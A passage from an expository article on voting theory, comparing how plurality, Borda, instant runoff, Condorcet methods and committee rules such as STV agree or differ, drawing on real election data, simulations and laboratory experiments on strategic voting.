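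Value restriction was more common than single-peaked preferences in Boehmer and Schaar's data, but it held in only 383 of the 6,000 elections, so it can account for at most about 7 per cent of the Condorcet winners. It is likely to fail in large public elections because almost any ranking will have a few voters who choose it. In Burlington, for example, at least 371 voters chose each of the six possible rankings of the last three candidates.

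### Opposite ballots cancel out

An election can include ABC, BCA and CAB ballots and still have no majority cycle. Whether there is a cycle depends on how many ballots of each ranking remain after opposite rankings cancel out. An ABC ballot and a CBA ballot together add one vote to each side of every comparison, so removing both leaves every margin unchanged. Once all pairs of opposite ballots are removed, at most three of the six rankings remain. There is a majority cycle only if these are ABC, BCA and CAB, or their three opposites, and each accounts for less than half of the remaining ballots.

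The 2021 race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis barely met this condition. A ballot that names only one of the last three candidates can count as half a ballot for each way of completing it, which does not affect the margins. After opposite ballots cancel, 317 of the 8,915 are left:

- 149 rank Arab first, Gordon second and Worlobah third.
- 46 rank Gordon first, Worlobah second and Arab third.
- 122 rank Worlobah first, Arab second and Gordon third.

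The largest group makes up 47 per cent of the total, just short of the half that would have prevented a cycle.

In Burlington, the equivalent calculation leaves 929 ballots, of which 759.5 rank Montroll first and 169.5 rank Kiss first, so Montroll is the Condorcet winner.

Cancelling opposite ballots also helps explain why the rules split into two groups. As in Nurmi's simulations with two opposing blocs, such ballots affect neither Borda scores nor head-to-head margins. But under plurality and the runoff rules, an ABC ballot and a CBA ballot give A and C one first place each and B none. In Burlington, 2,043 voters ranked Kiss first, Montroll second and Wright third, and 1,513 ranked them in the opposite order. These two groups largely cancelled out in the head-to-head comparisons, but they put both Kiss and Wright ahead of Montroll in first places.

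## Voters per candidate and the number of candidates

Boehmer and Schaar associate agreement between voting rules with two conditions, a Condorcet winner and a large number of voters per candidate. Their own elections had two voters per candidate, while the American ranked-choice elections in *BallotRank* had an average of 17,384.

A low ratio of voters to candidates could make voting rules disagree for several reasons. In a small electorate, chance has more influence on the result and exact ties are more common. More voters would reduce both effects, but a long list of candidates may still make the rules disagree, however many people vote.

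### Chance in small electorates

Suppose that 15 per cent of a large population would rank X first and 10 per cent would rank Y first. If *n* randomly chosen people vote, X's expected lead over Y in first-place votes is 0.05*n*, with a standard deviation of √(0.2475*n*).

| Voters | Expected lead | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 27 |

With 30 voters, Y gets more first places than X about 23 per cent of the time and ties with X another 13 per cent. With 3,000 voters, Y would need a swing of more than five standard deviations to overtake X, which practically never happens.

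Rules that use whole ballots are steadier. Suppose 60 per cent of the population prefers X to Y. Among 30 voters drawn at random, X's expected margin in a head-to-head comparison is 6 votes, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. Y wins only 10 per cent of the time, and the two tie 8 per cent of the time.

X has the same relative advantage over Y in first choices as head to head, because 15 to 10 is also a 60–40 split. But only a quarter of the voters rank either X or Y first, so with 30 voters, plurality compares the two on seven or eight ballots, while Copeland and minimax use all 30. Plurality would need about 124 voters to be as reliable as the other two rules are with 30. In a small electorate, Y can therefore win under plurality by chance while X still wins head to head, even if all three rules would elect X in the whole population.

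For plurality, the number of voters per candidate is a good guide to how much chance matters. If twice as many candidates stand and everyone's share of first places halves, X has 7.5 per cent and Y has 5 per cent. Plurality then needs 60 voters to give the same expected lead of 1.5 and standard deviation of 2.7. The head-to-head comparison still needs only 30, because the extra candidates don't affect how many people prefer X to Y.

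Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, studied how many randomly sampled ballots are needed to identify an election's winner. They defined the margin of victory as the smallest share of ballots that must change to produce a different winner. Halving this margin roughly quadruples the sample needed. For a given margin, the sample size needed under plurality does not depend on the number of voters or candidates. Under Borda and minimax, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For instant runoff, they proved only that a sample growing with the cube of the number of candidates is enough, though a much smaller one may suffice.

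These results fit the example above. Extra candidates make plurality less reliable because they split the first-place votes more ways, which shrinks the margins. If a favourite keeps a large lead over many minor candidates, a low ratio of voters to candidates does little harm.

### What more voters cannot change

When voters' preferences cause voting rules to disagree, a large electorate does not remove the disagreement, as the American Psychological Association's 2005 election showed. If every ballot in the original 100-voter election is copied 1,000 times, there are 100,000 voters, or about 33,333 per candidate. Plurality still elects A, instant runoff still elects B, and Borda and the Condorcet methods still elect C.

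More voters can reduce agreement. Suppose two large populations have the same distributions of preferences as the two 100-voter profiles from the beginning, before and after nine ballots changed. C is almost always the Condorcet winner in a sample of 100 or more voters from either population. The table gives the approximate percentage of samples in which plurality and instant runoff also elect C, with ties broken by lot.

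| Voters drawn | Plurality, original profile | Instant runoff, original profile | Plurality, nine ballots changed | Instant runoff, nine ballots changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 27 | 62 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 96 | Over 99 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the original population, C has the fewest first places, so instant runoff elects C only when chance puts C ahead of A or B in the sample. This happens less often as samples grow, so agreement with the Condorcet methods disappears. In the other population, C leads on first places, and the rules agree more often as samples grow. Regenwetter and colleagues proved this convergence for scoring rules.

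Simulated elections show the same stability. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) compares elections by how often voters put candidates in each position. With 100 candidates, raising the number of voters from 100 to 1,000 and then 2,000 preserved the differences between models and brought elections from most models closer to their model's average pattern. The urn model was an exception because copying leads each urn election to its own pattern.

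Bhattacharyya and Dey cite a result by Lirong Xia on voters who draw their ballots independently from the same distribution. Under most common rules, the number of ballots needed to change the winner is almost always proportional either to the number of voters or to its square root. The square root applies when the leading candidates are exactly level in the population, as they are under impartial culture. Chance differences also grow with the square root, so in that case a larger electorate never makes the result secure. This helps explain why adding voters made so little difference in Nurmi's simulations with random rankings.

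### Ties

Two equally popular candidates tie head to head about 14 per cent of the time with 30 voters, but 1.5 per cent of the time with 3,000. They cannot tie if the number of complete ballots is odd.

Such ties account for more than half of Boehmer and Schaar's elections without a Condorcet winner. In 28 per cent of the city rankings and 15 per cent of the Tour de France elections, an undefeated candidate tied with at least one other. The 12 indicators behind the city rankings can split 6–6 between two cities. If they do, drawing more ballots from them would not produce a clear favourite.

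Ties for first place explain much less of the disagreement between rules. Borda and plurality elected different candidates in 26 per cent of Boehmer and Schaar's elections, but at most about 6 per cent had tied winners under either rule. The two rules therefore had different sole winners in at least 20 per cent of the elections.

### Longer lists of candidates

In the simulations with random rankings described earlier, Condorcet winners became rarer and the rules disagreed more often as the number of candidates grew. There is also some evidence from public elections, but it concerns the stability of each rule, not agreement between rules.

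In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a voting rule by how consistent its results are. They divide the voters at random into two groups, apply the same rule to each group, and count the pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite orders. A tied pair counts as half a disagreement. They divide this count by its largest possible value, so 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed rankings. The test resembles bootstrapping, but it compares two halves of the electorate instead of repeated samples from it.

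One study applied several rules to 25 American instant-runoff elections held between 2008 and 2012. The elections in which every rule was consistent had few candidates, and those in which no rule was consistent had many. The table lists the five elections the study singles out, with ratios calculated from its figures.

| Election | Candidates | Voters | Voters per candidate | Disagreement between halves |
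|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley council, District 7, 2010 | 4 | 4,173 | 1,043 | Low |
| San Leandro council, District 4, 2012 | 5 | 23,236 | 4,647 | Low |
| San Francisco supervisor, District 6, 2010 | 15 | 21,188 | 1,413 | High |
| San Francisco supervisor, District 10, 2010 | 22 | 18,001 | 818 | High |
| San Francisco mayor, 2011 | 25 | 194,530 | 7,781 | High |

The San Francisco mayoral election had more than seven times as many voters per candidate as the Berkeley election, but its halves disagreed more. In these five elections, the number of candidates predicts disagreement better than the number of voters per candidate does.

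Berker and colleagues explain that a long ballot gives rankings more opportunities to differ. That accounts for how rarely the halves match exactly when there are many candidates. It does not fully explain the higher average disagreement, because they had already divided the number of reversed pairs by the largest number possible. Another likely reason is that a field of 25 includes many minor candidates with almost equal support, whose order a few ballots can change.

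The two halves may still elect the same person even if they rank those minor candidates differently. In 21 of the 25 elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves in every split the researchers tried, though the rule varied by election. Their chart leaves out ten elections in which every rule was perfectly consistent, and two Minneapolis elections with 379 and 477 candidates, where disagreement was exceptionally high.

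### Elections between films

Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, built millions of elections with few candidates and hundreds of voters. They used about 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5, that Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between 2002 and 2005. Any three films became an election if at least 350 people had given each of the three a different score. Each of those people counted as a voter who ranked the films by score.

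To keep the search manageable, the researchers randomly divided the films into ten groups and looked for elections within each group. They found about 14 million elections with three films and 11 million with four. A typical three-film election had just under 600 voters, or nearly 200 per film, and a typical four-film election had about 450 voters, or a little over 110 per film.

Majority cycles of any kind appeared in fewer than 0.4 per cent of the elections. When there was a Condorcet winner, plurality, Borda and instant runoff each elected it about 95 per cent of the time. With three films, a rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top two films is the same as antiplurality, and it elected the Condorcet winner less often, about 88 per cent of the time.

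Mattei and colleagues also compared each rule's ranking with Copeland's. The average match was about 98 per cent for both Borda and instant runoff, whether there were three or four films. For plurality, it fell from about 92 per cent with three films to 87 per cent with four. These percentages appear to be average Spearman correlations rather than rates of winner agreement, because the paper describes calculating Spearman's coefficient and calls the plurality figures a correlation.

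The fall for plurality fits the idea that extra candidates make first places less informative. But the four-film elections also had fewer voters and required customers to use four different scores out of five, so the extra film may not be the only cause. The top-two rule improved from about 90 to 96 per cent when a fourth film was added, so a longer list does not hurt every rule.

The researchers' selection method probably increased agreement between the voting rules. They excluded anyone who gave two of the films the same score, which favours groups of films that differ clearly in quality. Mattei and colleagues warn of this selection bias, and note that most people would rate *The Godfather* above *Mega Shark vs. Crocosaurus*. The elections also share many voters and films, so the 25 million elections provide much less evidence than 25 million independent ones would.

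### Internet polls

*BallotRank* includes 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), which provide real ballots from small electorates. Only 73.62 per cent of these polls had a Condorcet winner.

The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters, nine choices and nearly seven voters per choice. The last figure is higher than 33 divided by nine, which is 3.7, because it is the average of the polls' individual ratios, and polls with many voters and few choices raise it. The average ratio was 719 in Scotland, 8,588 in Australia and 17,384 in the United States. Despite the lower ratio, Scottish elections had a Condorcet winner almost as often as American ones, 98.7 per cent of the time against 99.6, so the ratio seems to matter little once there are hundreds of voters per candidate.

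Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, counted a slightly larger set from the same CIVS release, along with other collections, including the Stable Voting dataset, which also consists of small elections.

| Elections | Number | Without a Condorcet winner (%) | Average voters | Average candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 974 | 21 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
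| CIVS | 22,477 | 27 | 26.7 | 9.8 |
| Political | 364 | 0.3 | 44,578 | 8.9 |

The CIVS polls and the political elections had similar numbers of candidates, so the number of candidates cannot explain why the polls so often lacked a Condorcet winner. The size of the electorate is a more plausible reason. But the Stable Voting elections had a Condorcet winner more often than the CIVS polls, even though they had fewer voters and, dividing average voters by average candidates, fewer voters per candidate. This may be because they also had fewer candidates.

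The two counts of CIVS polls also give an estimate of the size of the polls without a Condorcet winner. Both counts include almost the same number of polls with a Condorcet winner, about 16,425. Subtracting those polls' voters and choices from the totals leaves averages of roughly ten voters and 12 choices for the rest. With ten voters, two equally popular choices tie about a quarter of the time, so many of these polls may have lacked a Condorcet winner because of ties rather than cycles.

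To protect privacy, CIVS randomly drops about 10 per cent of ballots from the data it releases, according to its *Conditions of data release*. The data include polls with as few as three voters. A ten-voter poll loses one ballot on average, which is enough to turn a one-vote victory into a tie or to break a tie. The rate of Condorcet winners may therefore have been higher or lower in the original polls than in the released data.

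Besides small electorates, another possible explanation is that people were choosing between similar things. Researchers cannot check this because CIVS removes the poll's title and the names of the choices. But the voters were not choosing at random, because random rankings from about as many voters and candidates produce a Condorcet winner only about half the time.

Two rules can also agree when there is no Condorcet winner. Ding and colleagues compared the two versions of minimax that elected different candidates in Minneapolis, and found that they chose different winners in 9 per cent of the CIVS polls without a Condorcet winner, or about 2.4 per cent of all the polls. Rules that differ more, such as Borda and plurality, could disagree much more often.

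### Testing the claim

All 6,000 of Boehmer and Schaar's elections had 30 voters and 15 candidates, so their results cannot show how agreement changes with the number of voters per candidate. Differences in agreement between the datasets, such as the large one between the UFC and city rankings, must have other causes.

Many of the electorates were also smaller than they appear. In seven of the 12 datasets, the researchers drew ballots from complete elections that averaged fewer than 20 voters. In the city rankings, a typical set of 30 ballots consisted of copies of about 11 of the 12 indicators. The source elections for college football by season were similarly small, averaging 12.6 ballots. Yet nearly all of the football elections had a Condorcet winner, while most of the city elections did not. The football ballots were much more alike, which suggests that voting rules can agree almost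 completely even in a very small electorate if its ballots are similar.

The claim about voters per candidate rests on a comparison with earlier studies, most of which used elections with three to five candidates and far more voters. Those studies also used real ballots instead of laps or music charts, and found more Condorcet winners. Any of these differences could explain why the voting rules agreed more often in those studies.

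The number of voters per candidate should matter for full rankings because, as Boehmer and Schaar point out, plurality separates candidates poorly when that number is low. Their elections had about four different first choices on average, so about 11 of the 15 candidates tied with zero first places. Plurality cannot rank those 11 meaningfully, but the winner only has to come from the other four, who share 30 first places.

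A researcher could isolate the effect of the ratio of voters to candidates by starting with a large set of ranked ballots from one election, such as the 3,800 complete ballots for nine candidates in Dublin West. The researcher would draw random samples of different sizes, keep either all nine candidates or a random three, and apply the same voting rules each time. Odd sample sizes would prevent head-to-head ties. The table shows the approximate number of voters per candidate in this experiment.

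| Voters drawn | Three candidates | Nine candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10 | 3 |
| 93 | 31 | 10 |
| 279 | 93 | 31 |

If the ratio of voters to candidates determines agreement, 31 voters choosing among three candidates should produce about as much agreement as 93 voters choosing among nine. If agreement is lower with nine, the number of candidates has a separate effect. Within each column, the population's preferences and the number of candidates stay the same, so the results would show how much disagreement comes from chance. Repeating the experiment with even sample sizes, such as 30 and 92, would show the effect of ties. The experiment would need several source elections, since a single one might resemble either of the 100-voter profiles.

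Popov and colleagues carried out part of this design. They drew small samples from American Psychological Association elections and found that the rules still agreed. But every election had five candidates, so they could not separate the effect of the number of voters per candidate from the effect of the total number of voters.

PrefLib's *Electoral Reform Society (ERS) Data (00007)* could provide a further check. It contains 86 elections held by unions, professional associations and non-profit organisations, with 9 to 3,419 voters and 3 to 29 candidates, so the number of voters per candidate varies within one broad kind of election. However, larger organisations may differ from smaller ones in other ways, and many of the ballots are truncated. Random samples of ballots from the larger elections would show whether the voting rules still agree when there are as few voters as in the smaller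 elections.

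## Full rankings and committees

Two rules can elect the same person and still rank the other candidates differently. That makes no difference in a mayoral election, but it matters when a ranking decides who gets onto a shortlist or who fills the second and third seats on a council. *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* (McCune, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-candidate profile that shows both effects.

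| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 52 | A, B, C, D |
| 48 | C, D, A, B |

A has a majority of first places, so plurality, both runoff rules, Copeland and minimax all elect A. Borda does too, by 204 points to C's 196. But the rules disagree about second place. Head-to-head majorities rank the candidates A, B, C, D, with B beating C by 52 to 48. Borda ranks them A, C, B, D, with 104 points for B and 96 for D. C finishes above B because the 52 voters who prefer B to C put B only one place higher, while the other 48 put C three places higher. Plurality also puts C second, but B and D tie because neither has any first places.

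### Rankings of 15 candidates

John Kemeny's rule chooses a whole ranking at once. It scores each possible ranking by counting the pairs of candidates that each ballot puts in the opposite order, then adding the counts across all ballots. The ranking with the lowest total wins, as *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) explains. In the example, ABCD matches 52 ballots exactly and conflicts with each of the other 48 on four pairs, for a total of 192. Borda's ranking, ACBD, conflicts with each ballot in the first group on one pair and each in the second on three, for a total of 52 + 144 = 196. Kemeny's rule gives the same order as the majorities, as it always does when there are no cycles or tied comparisons. With 15 candidates there are about 1.3 trillion possible rankings. Finding the best one is NP-hard, as *Learning to Elect* (2021) notes, so no known method is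 fast for every large election.

Boehmer and Schaar also compared full rankings in the same elections, which had 30 voters and 15 candidates. They added Kemeny's rule to the five rules they had tested on winners. Only Kemeny, Borda and Copeland had average Spearman correlations above 0.5 with one another. In rankings of 15 candidates, a correlation of 0.5 means a candidate's two positions typically differ by about four places. Yet every pair of the original five rules chose the same winner in at least 74 per cent of these elections.

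Agreement on the winner and agreement on the full ranking differed most in the UFC rankings. Plurality elected the Condorcet winner every time, but its full ranking had a very low correlation with every other rule's. All the other pairs of rules had average correlations of at least 0.63, and Copeland and Kemeny reached 0.98. Boehmer and Schaar were surprised that plurality differed so much from plurality with runoff, but ties may explain it. Suppose all 30 voters cast the same ranking of 15 candidates. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny reproduce it exactly. Plurality gives the favourite 30 votes and the other 14 candidates none, so an arbitrary tie-break has to order those 14. The resulting ranking has an average correlation of only about 0.19 with the voters' ranking.

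Instant runoff runs into the same ties, but the researchers broke them using the first voter's preferences, which are close to everyone else's when voters are nearly unanimous. Plurality with runoff correlated at 0.95 with instant runoff in these elections, so it probably benefited from the same tie-break.

*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) used simulations to compare Borda's and plurality's rankings with Kemeny's as voters' rankings became more varied. Borda's ranking stayed close to Kemeny's throughout, while plurality's was far from it when voters were most alike.

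In the city rankings, most rules gave uncorrelated results, and even the strongest correlations were low. Ties under plurality cannot fully explain this, because Kemeny, Borda and Copeland use every position on the ballot. The indicators conflict almost as much as random rankings would, so they contain little common order for any rule to reflect.

The results were very different in the American Psychological Association's elections, where the seven rules Popova compared often agreed on the whole order. Boehmer and Schaar attribute part of the difference to earlier studies having fewer candidates and many more voters, which makes it easier to tell the candidates apart using plurality.

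### Two ways to fill several seats

The simplest way to elect a committee is to take the top names from a ranking. If there are two seats to fill in the four-candidate profile, the majority order elects A and B, while Borda elects A and C. Other rules are designed specifically for committees and have different aims.

The single transferable vote (STV) is designed for proportional representation, so that a large enough minority wins some seats. With *V* voters and *S* seats, the quota is *V*/(*S* + 1), rounded down, plus 1. A candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat, and any surplus passes to the next choices on that candidate's ballots, with each ballot counting at a fraction of its full value. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those ballots pass to their next choices. This continues until all the seats are full. In the example the quota is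 34, so A, with 52 votes, and C, with 48, both win seats immediately.

Sequential ranked-choice voting fills each seat by a separate instant runoff. After each one, officials delete the winner from the original ballots and count them all again at full value. A wins the first seat. The same 52 voters then have B at the top of their ballots, so B beats C by 52 to 48. Electing A uses up 34 of the majority's 52 votes under STV but none under the sequential rule, so the same majority can fill every seat. The Utah cities of Payson and Vineyard introduced this rule for council elections in 2019, and some Australian elections used it much earlier.

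A and B also form the Condorcet committee, a set in which every member beats every candidate outside it head to head.

These ballots meet both conditions associated with agreement on a single winner. A is the Condorcet winner, and copying each ballot 1,000 times would give 25,000 voters per candidate without changing either committee. The preferences are also single-peaked, with the candidates in the order B, A, C, D. The committees differ because STV divides the seats between the two groups of voters, while the sequential rule gives both seats to the larger group.

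### Scottish council wards

McCune and colleagues applied sequential ranked-choice voting and STV to 1,070 Scottish council elections, nearly all for three or four seats. The two rules chose different sets of winners in 485 elections (45.3 per cent). Of the 1,052 elections with a Condorcet committee, sequential ranked-choice voting chose that committee in 1,024 (97.3 per cent) and STV in 56.1 per cent.

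Small electorates do not explain the disagreement. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) gives a median of 4,863 voters and a minimum of 661 for Scottish elections of this kind. The lack of a majority favourite does not explain it either. Under impartial culture, with six candidates and three seats, about 42 per cent of elections have a Condorcet committee. In Scotland 98 per cent had one, but the two rules still disagreed nearly half the time.

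Matching a whole committee is a stricter test than matching one winner. In 474 of the 485 disagreements the committees differed by one member, and in the other 11 by two. The rules filled only about 13 per cent of seats differently, but these differences often changed which parties had a councillor. STV elected members of more parties than the sequential rule in 293 elections, and of fewer parties in none.

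In the 2022 election in Strathtay, in Perth and Kinross, two Conservatives, two members of the Scottish National Party (SNP) and one Liberal Democrat competed for three seats. The Conservatives together had 34.9 per cent of first places, more than the quota of just over a quarter of the votes. STV elected one candidate from each party. Sequential ranked-choice voting would have elected both SNP candidates and the Liberal Democrat. Under that result, 54.5 per cent of voters would have had all of their top three elected, or everyone they ranked if they ranked fewer, compared with 10.4 per cent under STV. But 15.3 per cent would have had none of their top three elected, compared with 1.3 per cent under STV.

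A party in the political middle can gain even more from the sequential rule. In St Andrews in 2012, STV elected one councillor each from the SNP, the Liberal Democrats, the Conservatives and Labour. The sequential rule would have elected three Liberal Democrats and a Conservative. One of the three, Sangster, was ranked first on only 298 ballots, while the STV quota was 883. But once the leading Liberal Democrat had won a seat and was removed from the ballots, most of that candidate's support went to Sangster, who won the next runoff by 2,120 to 1,271.

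*Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025) compared five rules on the same 1,070 elections. Meek's version of STV recalculates the quota as ballots run out of names. The expanding approvals rule counts voters' first choices, then their top two, then their top three, and elects a candidate once a quota of voters has ranked that candidate high enough. The single non-transferable vote elects the candidates with the most first places. The table shows the percentage of elections in which each pair of rules chose different committees.

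| | Meek STV | Expanding approvals | Single non-transferable vote | Sequential ranked-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish STV | 10.1 | 24.5 | 25.9 | 45.3 |
| Meek STV | – | 21.5 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| Expanding approvals | – | – | 42.2 | 42.9 |
| Single non-transferable vote | – | – | – | 56.0 |

In about three-quarters of the elections, Scottish STV elected the candidates with the most first-place votes, so transfers did not change who won. The sequential rule differed most from the others, but even the two versions of STV disagreed in one election in ten.

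The usual axiom for proportional rules, proportionality for solid coalitions, hardly distinguishes between these rules on these ballots. In a three-seat ward, it requires that if a third of the voters rank the same group of candidates above everyone else, at least one of that group wins. Larger blocs are entitled to more seats. STV always satisfies the axiom and the sequential rule can violate it, but Bardal and colleagues found only nine elections in which it did.

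The axiom rarely matters because voters seldom form such blocs. In Ward 2 of Midlothian in 2012, Labour's two candidates had 2,099 of 5,132 first places, but only 1,624 voters ranked both of them above everyone else, short of the 1,711 required. All 35 possible committees satisfied the axiom. Filling in the truncated ballots raised the sequential rule's violations from nine to only 55. Rules that almost always satisfy this axiom still often elect different committees, whereas single-winner rules usually elect the same person even when they satisfy different axioms.

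### Fourteen committee rules

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, a paper published in its final form in 2026, compared 14 committee rules on 13 axioms. They used two measures:

- The axiom violation rate is the share of all combinations of an axiom and a profile in which the rule's committee violates the axiom.
- The distance between two rules is the number of members by which their committees differ, divided by the largest number by which they could differ, and averaged over all profiles.

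With seven candidates and three seats, for example, two committees that share two members are ⅓ apart. Across all committee sizes with seven candidates, a randomly picked committee is at an average distance of 0.71 from any rule's choice.

The researchers generated profiles with 50 voters and five to seven candidates from 16 distributions. These ranged from impartial culture to electorates in which everyone casts the same ranking. They included the Mallows and urn models, single-peaked preferences and eight spatial models. In "stratified" profiles, all voters prefer one group of candidates to the rest but rank the candidates within each group at random. For rules that use approval ballots, each voter approved as many top choices as there were seats.

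Several of the rules need a short description:

- Bloc voting elects the candidates with the most approvals.
- Proportional approval voting gives a committee 1 point for a voter's first approved member, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on.
- E Pluribus Hugo splits one point per voter among the approved candidates still in the race, and eliminates weak candidates one at a time.
- Chamberlin–Courant maximises the number of voters who approve at least one member. A sequential version adds members one by one, and a lexicographic version breaks ties by counting voters who approve two members, then three.
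- Minimax approval minimises the mismatch between the committee and the voter whose approvals it fits worst.

The table gives distances for seven candidates. The real profiles come from PrefLib, which had fewer than 60 suitable profiles in total across all three numbers of candidates.

| Rules compared | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc and E Pluribus Hugo | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bloc and proportional approval | 0.07 | 0.03 |
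| Borda and bloc | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Borda and STV | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| STV and single non-transferable vote | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Chamberlin–Courant and its lexicographic version | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Chamberlin–Courant and its sequential version | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Minimax approval and sequential Chamberlin–Courant | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Bloc voting favors individually popular candidates and proportional approval voting is meant to represent groups, yet the two rules almost always agreed. At the other extreme, minimax approval and sequential Chamberlin–Courant chose committees that had less in common than two random committees. Caiata and colleagues conclude that these two rules have incompatible goals.

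Ties account for some of the large distances. The lexicographic version of Chamberlin–Courant always picks one of the committees that tie for first under the basic version, so the distance of 0.44 between the two versions comes entirely from tie-breaking.

In the simulations with seven candidates, Borda had the lowest average violation rate of the 14 rules, at 2.1 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for STV and 23.7 per cent for random committees. STV never violated proportionality for solid coalitions, but it passed over a Condorcet committee in 44 per cent of profiles. Borda violated proportionality for solid coalitions in 4.4 per cent of profiles and passed over a Condorcet committee in 12.5 per cent. On the real profiles, STV averaged 2.7 per cent and Borda 3.0, a difference too small to mean much with so few elections. The researchers also trained neural networks to choose committees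 with few violations. The networks' average violation rate was 1.7 per cent on simulated ballots, lower than Borda's, but 10.2 per cent on the real ones.

Voting rules with different aims can elect different committees even when all voters agree. Suppose 50 voters all rank seven candidates ABCDEFG in an election for three seats. Borda, bloc voting and STV elect A, B and C. Under the single non-transferable vote, A receives all 50 votes and a tie-break fills the other two seats. Chamberlin–Courant counts only whether each voter has at least one approved member on the committee, so A, F and G score as well as A, B and C. Caiata and colleagues found unusually high violation rates for the last two rules on identical ballots, which they attribute to these ties.

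## Experiments in which voters cast different ballots

The main objection to recounts is that voters might have cast different ballots under a different rule. In the 1950s, the French political scientist Maurice Duverger distinguished two effects of an electoral system, and *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections* (Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues, 2012) applies his distinction to single-winner elections. A recount measures only the mechanical effect, which is the way a rule turns votes into a winner. The psychological effect comes before the vote, when voters, parties and candidates foresee the mechanical effect and change what they do.

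### What a recount holds fixed

In the first 100-voter profile above, A has 38 first places, B has 34 and C has 28, and 51 voters rank A last. If everyone votes for their real favourite, plurality elects A. The 51 can prevent this in either of two ways. If five of the 17 CBA voters switch to B, B wins by 39 to 38. If 11 of the 34 BCA voters switch to C, C wins by 39 to 38. But if both groups switch at once, A still wins, with 38 votes to C's 34 and B's 28. Plurality can therefore agree with instant runoff, with the Condorcet methods or with neither, depending on how well the voters coordinate.

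Strategic voting can also hide disagreement between rules when researchers recount the ballots. Instant runoff elects B on the sincere ballots, but the 38 ACB voters prefer C to B. If seven of them rank C first, C has 35 first places, B has 34 and A has 31. Instant runoff then eliminates A and elects C. Plurality, Borda and the Condorcet methods also elect C on these ballots, so a researcher would record complete agreement, although the rules would elect three different candidates on the sincere ballots.

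Candidates can respond to the rule too. If C expects to come third under plurality and decides not to stand, B beats A by 51 to 49. All the ranked rules then agree, because only two candidates remain. Under Borda or Copeland, C would have good reason to stand and would win. Robert Weber's *Approval Voting* adds that the voting system can affect how parties form and split, and what positions candidates take.

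A new rule may also require voters to provide different information. Recounts under approval voting therefore depend on an assumption about which options voters would approve. For example, Song's figure of 24 per cent for disagreement between plurality and approval in German surveys depends on a cut-off for approval.

### A split majority in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can give people known preferences by paying them according to who wins. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996) did this in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* with groups of 14 volunteers from undergraduate and MBA classes at the University of Iowa.

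| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Eight of the 14 voters prefer both Orange and Green to Blue. Blue is therefore a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every rival head to head. Everyone knew the whole table but not who else was in their group. Each group held eight elections in a row under plurality, approval or Borda, and learned the result each time. The researchers then shuffled the participants into new groups. Half the sessions had a non-binding poll before each election. There were 288 elections, 96 under each rule.

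With sincere ballots, plurality would elect Blue every time, by 6 votes to 4 and 4. Borda would never elect Blue, who would get 12 points, because Orange and Green would share the other 30 and at least one of them would get 15 or more. The two rules would therefore always disagree if applied to sincere rankings. The table shows the percentage of elections Blue actually won, with ties counted as fractions of a win.

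| Rule | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26 | 20 |
| Approval | 19 | 15 |
| Borda | 10 | 11 |

Strategic voting changed the results under both rules, narrowing the difference between plurality and Borda from 100 percentage points to 16 without polls and 9 with them. Under plurality, supporters of Orange and Green gave about 37 per cent of their votes to their second choice, so one of the two usually had enough votes to beat Blue. Under Borda, these voters gave their single point to Blue to hold back their second choice on 19 per cent of their ballots without polls and 14 per cent with them, and Blue sometimes won as a result.

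The rules changed how people voted as well as who won. The third-placed candidate received about 10 per cent of the votes on average under plurality, but between 26 and 30 per cent under approval and Borda, where the races were much closer.

Polls helped voters coordinate under plurality. Orange and Green had different totals in 44 of the 48 plurality polls, and the one ahead won or tied for first in 41 of the elections that followed. In the other four polls their totals were equal, and Blue then won three elections and tied for first in the fourth. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) had earlier found that, after a poll, whichever of the two majority candidates was listed first on the ballot usually won.

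Polls were much less useful under Borda, because voters had reasons to mislead each other. Blue's supporters wanted Blue to look weak so that other voters would feel safe giving it a point, and they abstained from more than two-thirds of the polls. The candidate leading a Borda poll won or tied for first in only 18 of 42 elections.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that the rules changed voters' behaviour than that they changed how often Blue won. The difference in Blue's wins between plurality and the other two rules narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers had only one set of 28 people for each combination of rule and polling, and the elections within a group were not independent. The results also cannot show how often the rules would elect the same winner, because Orange and Green were interchangeable and each group had to settle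 on one of them.

### Five candidates along a line

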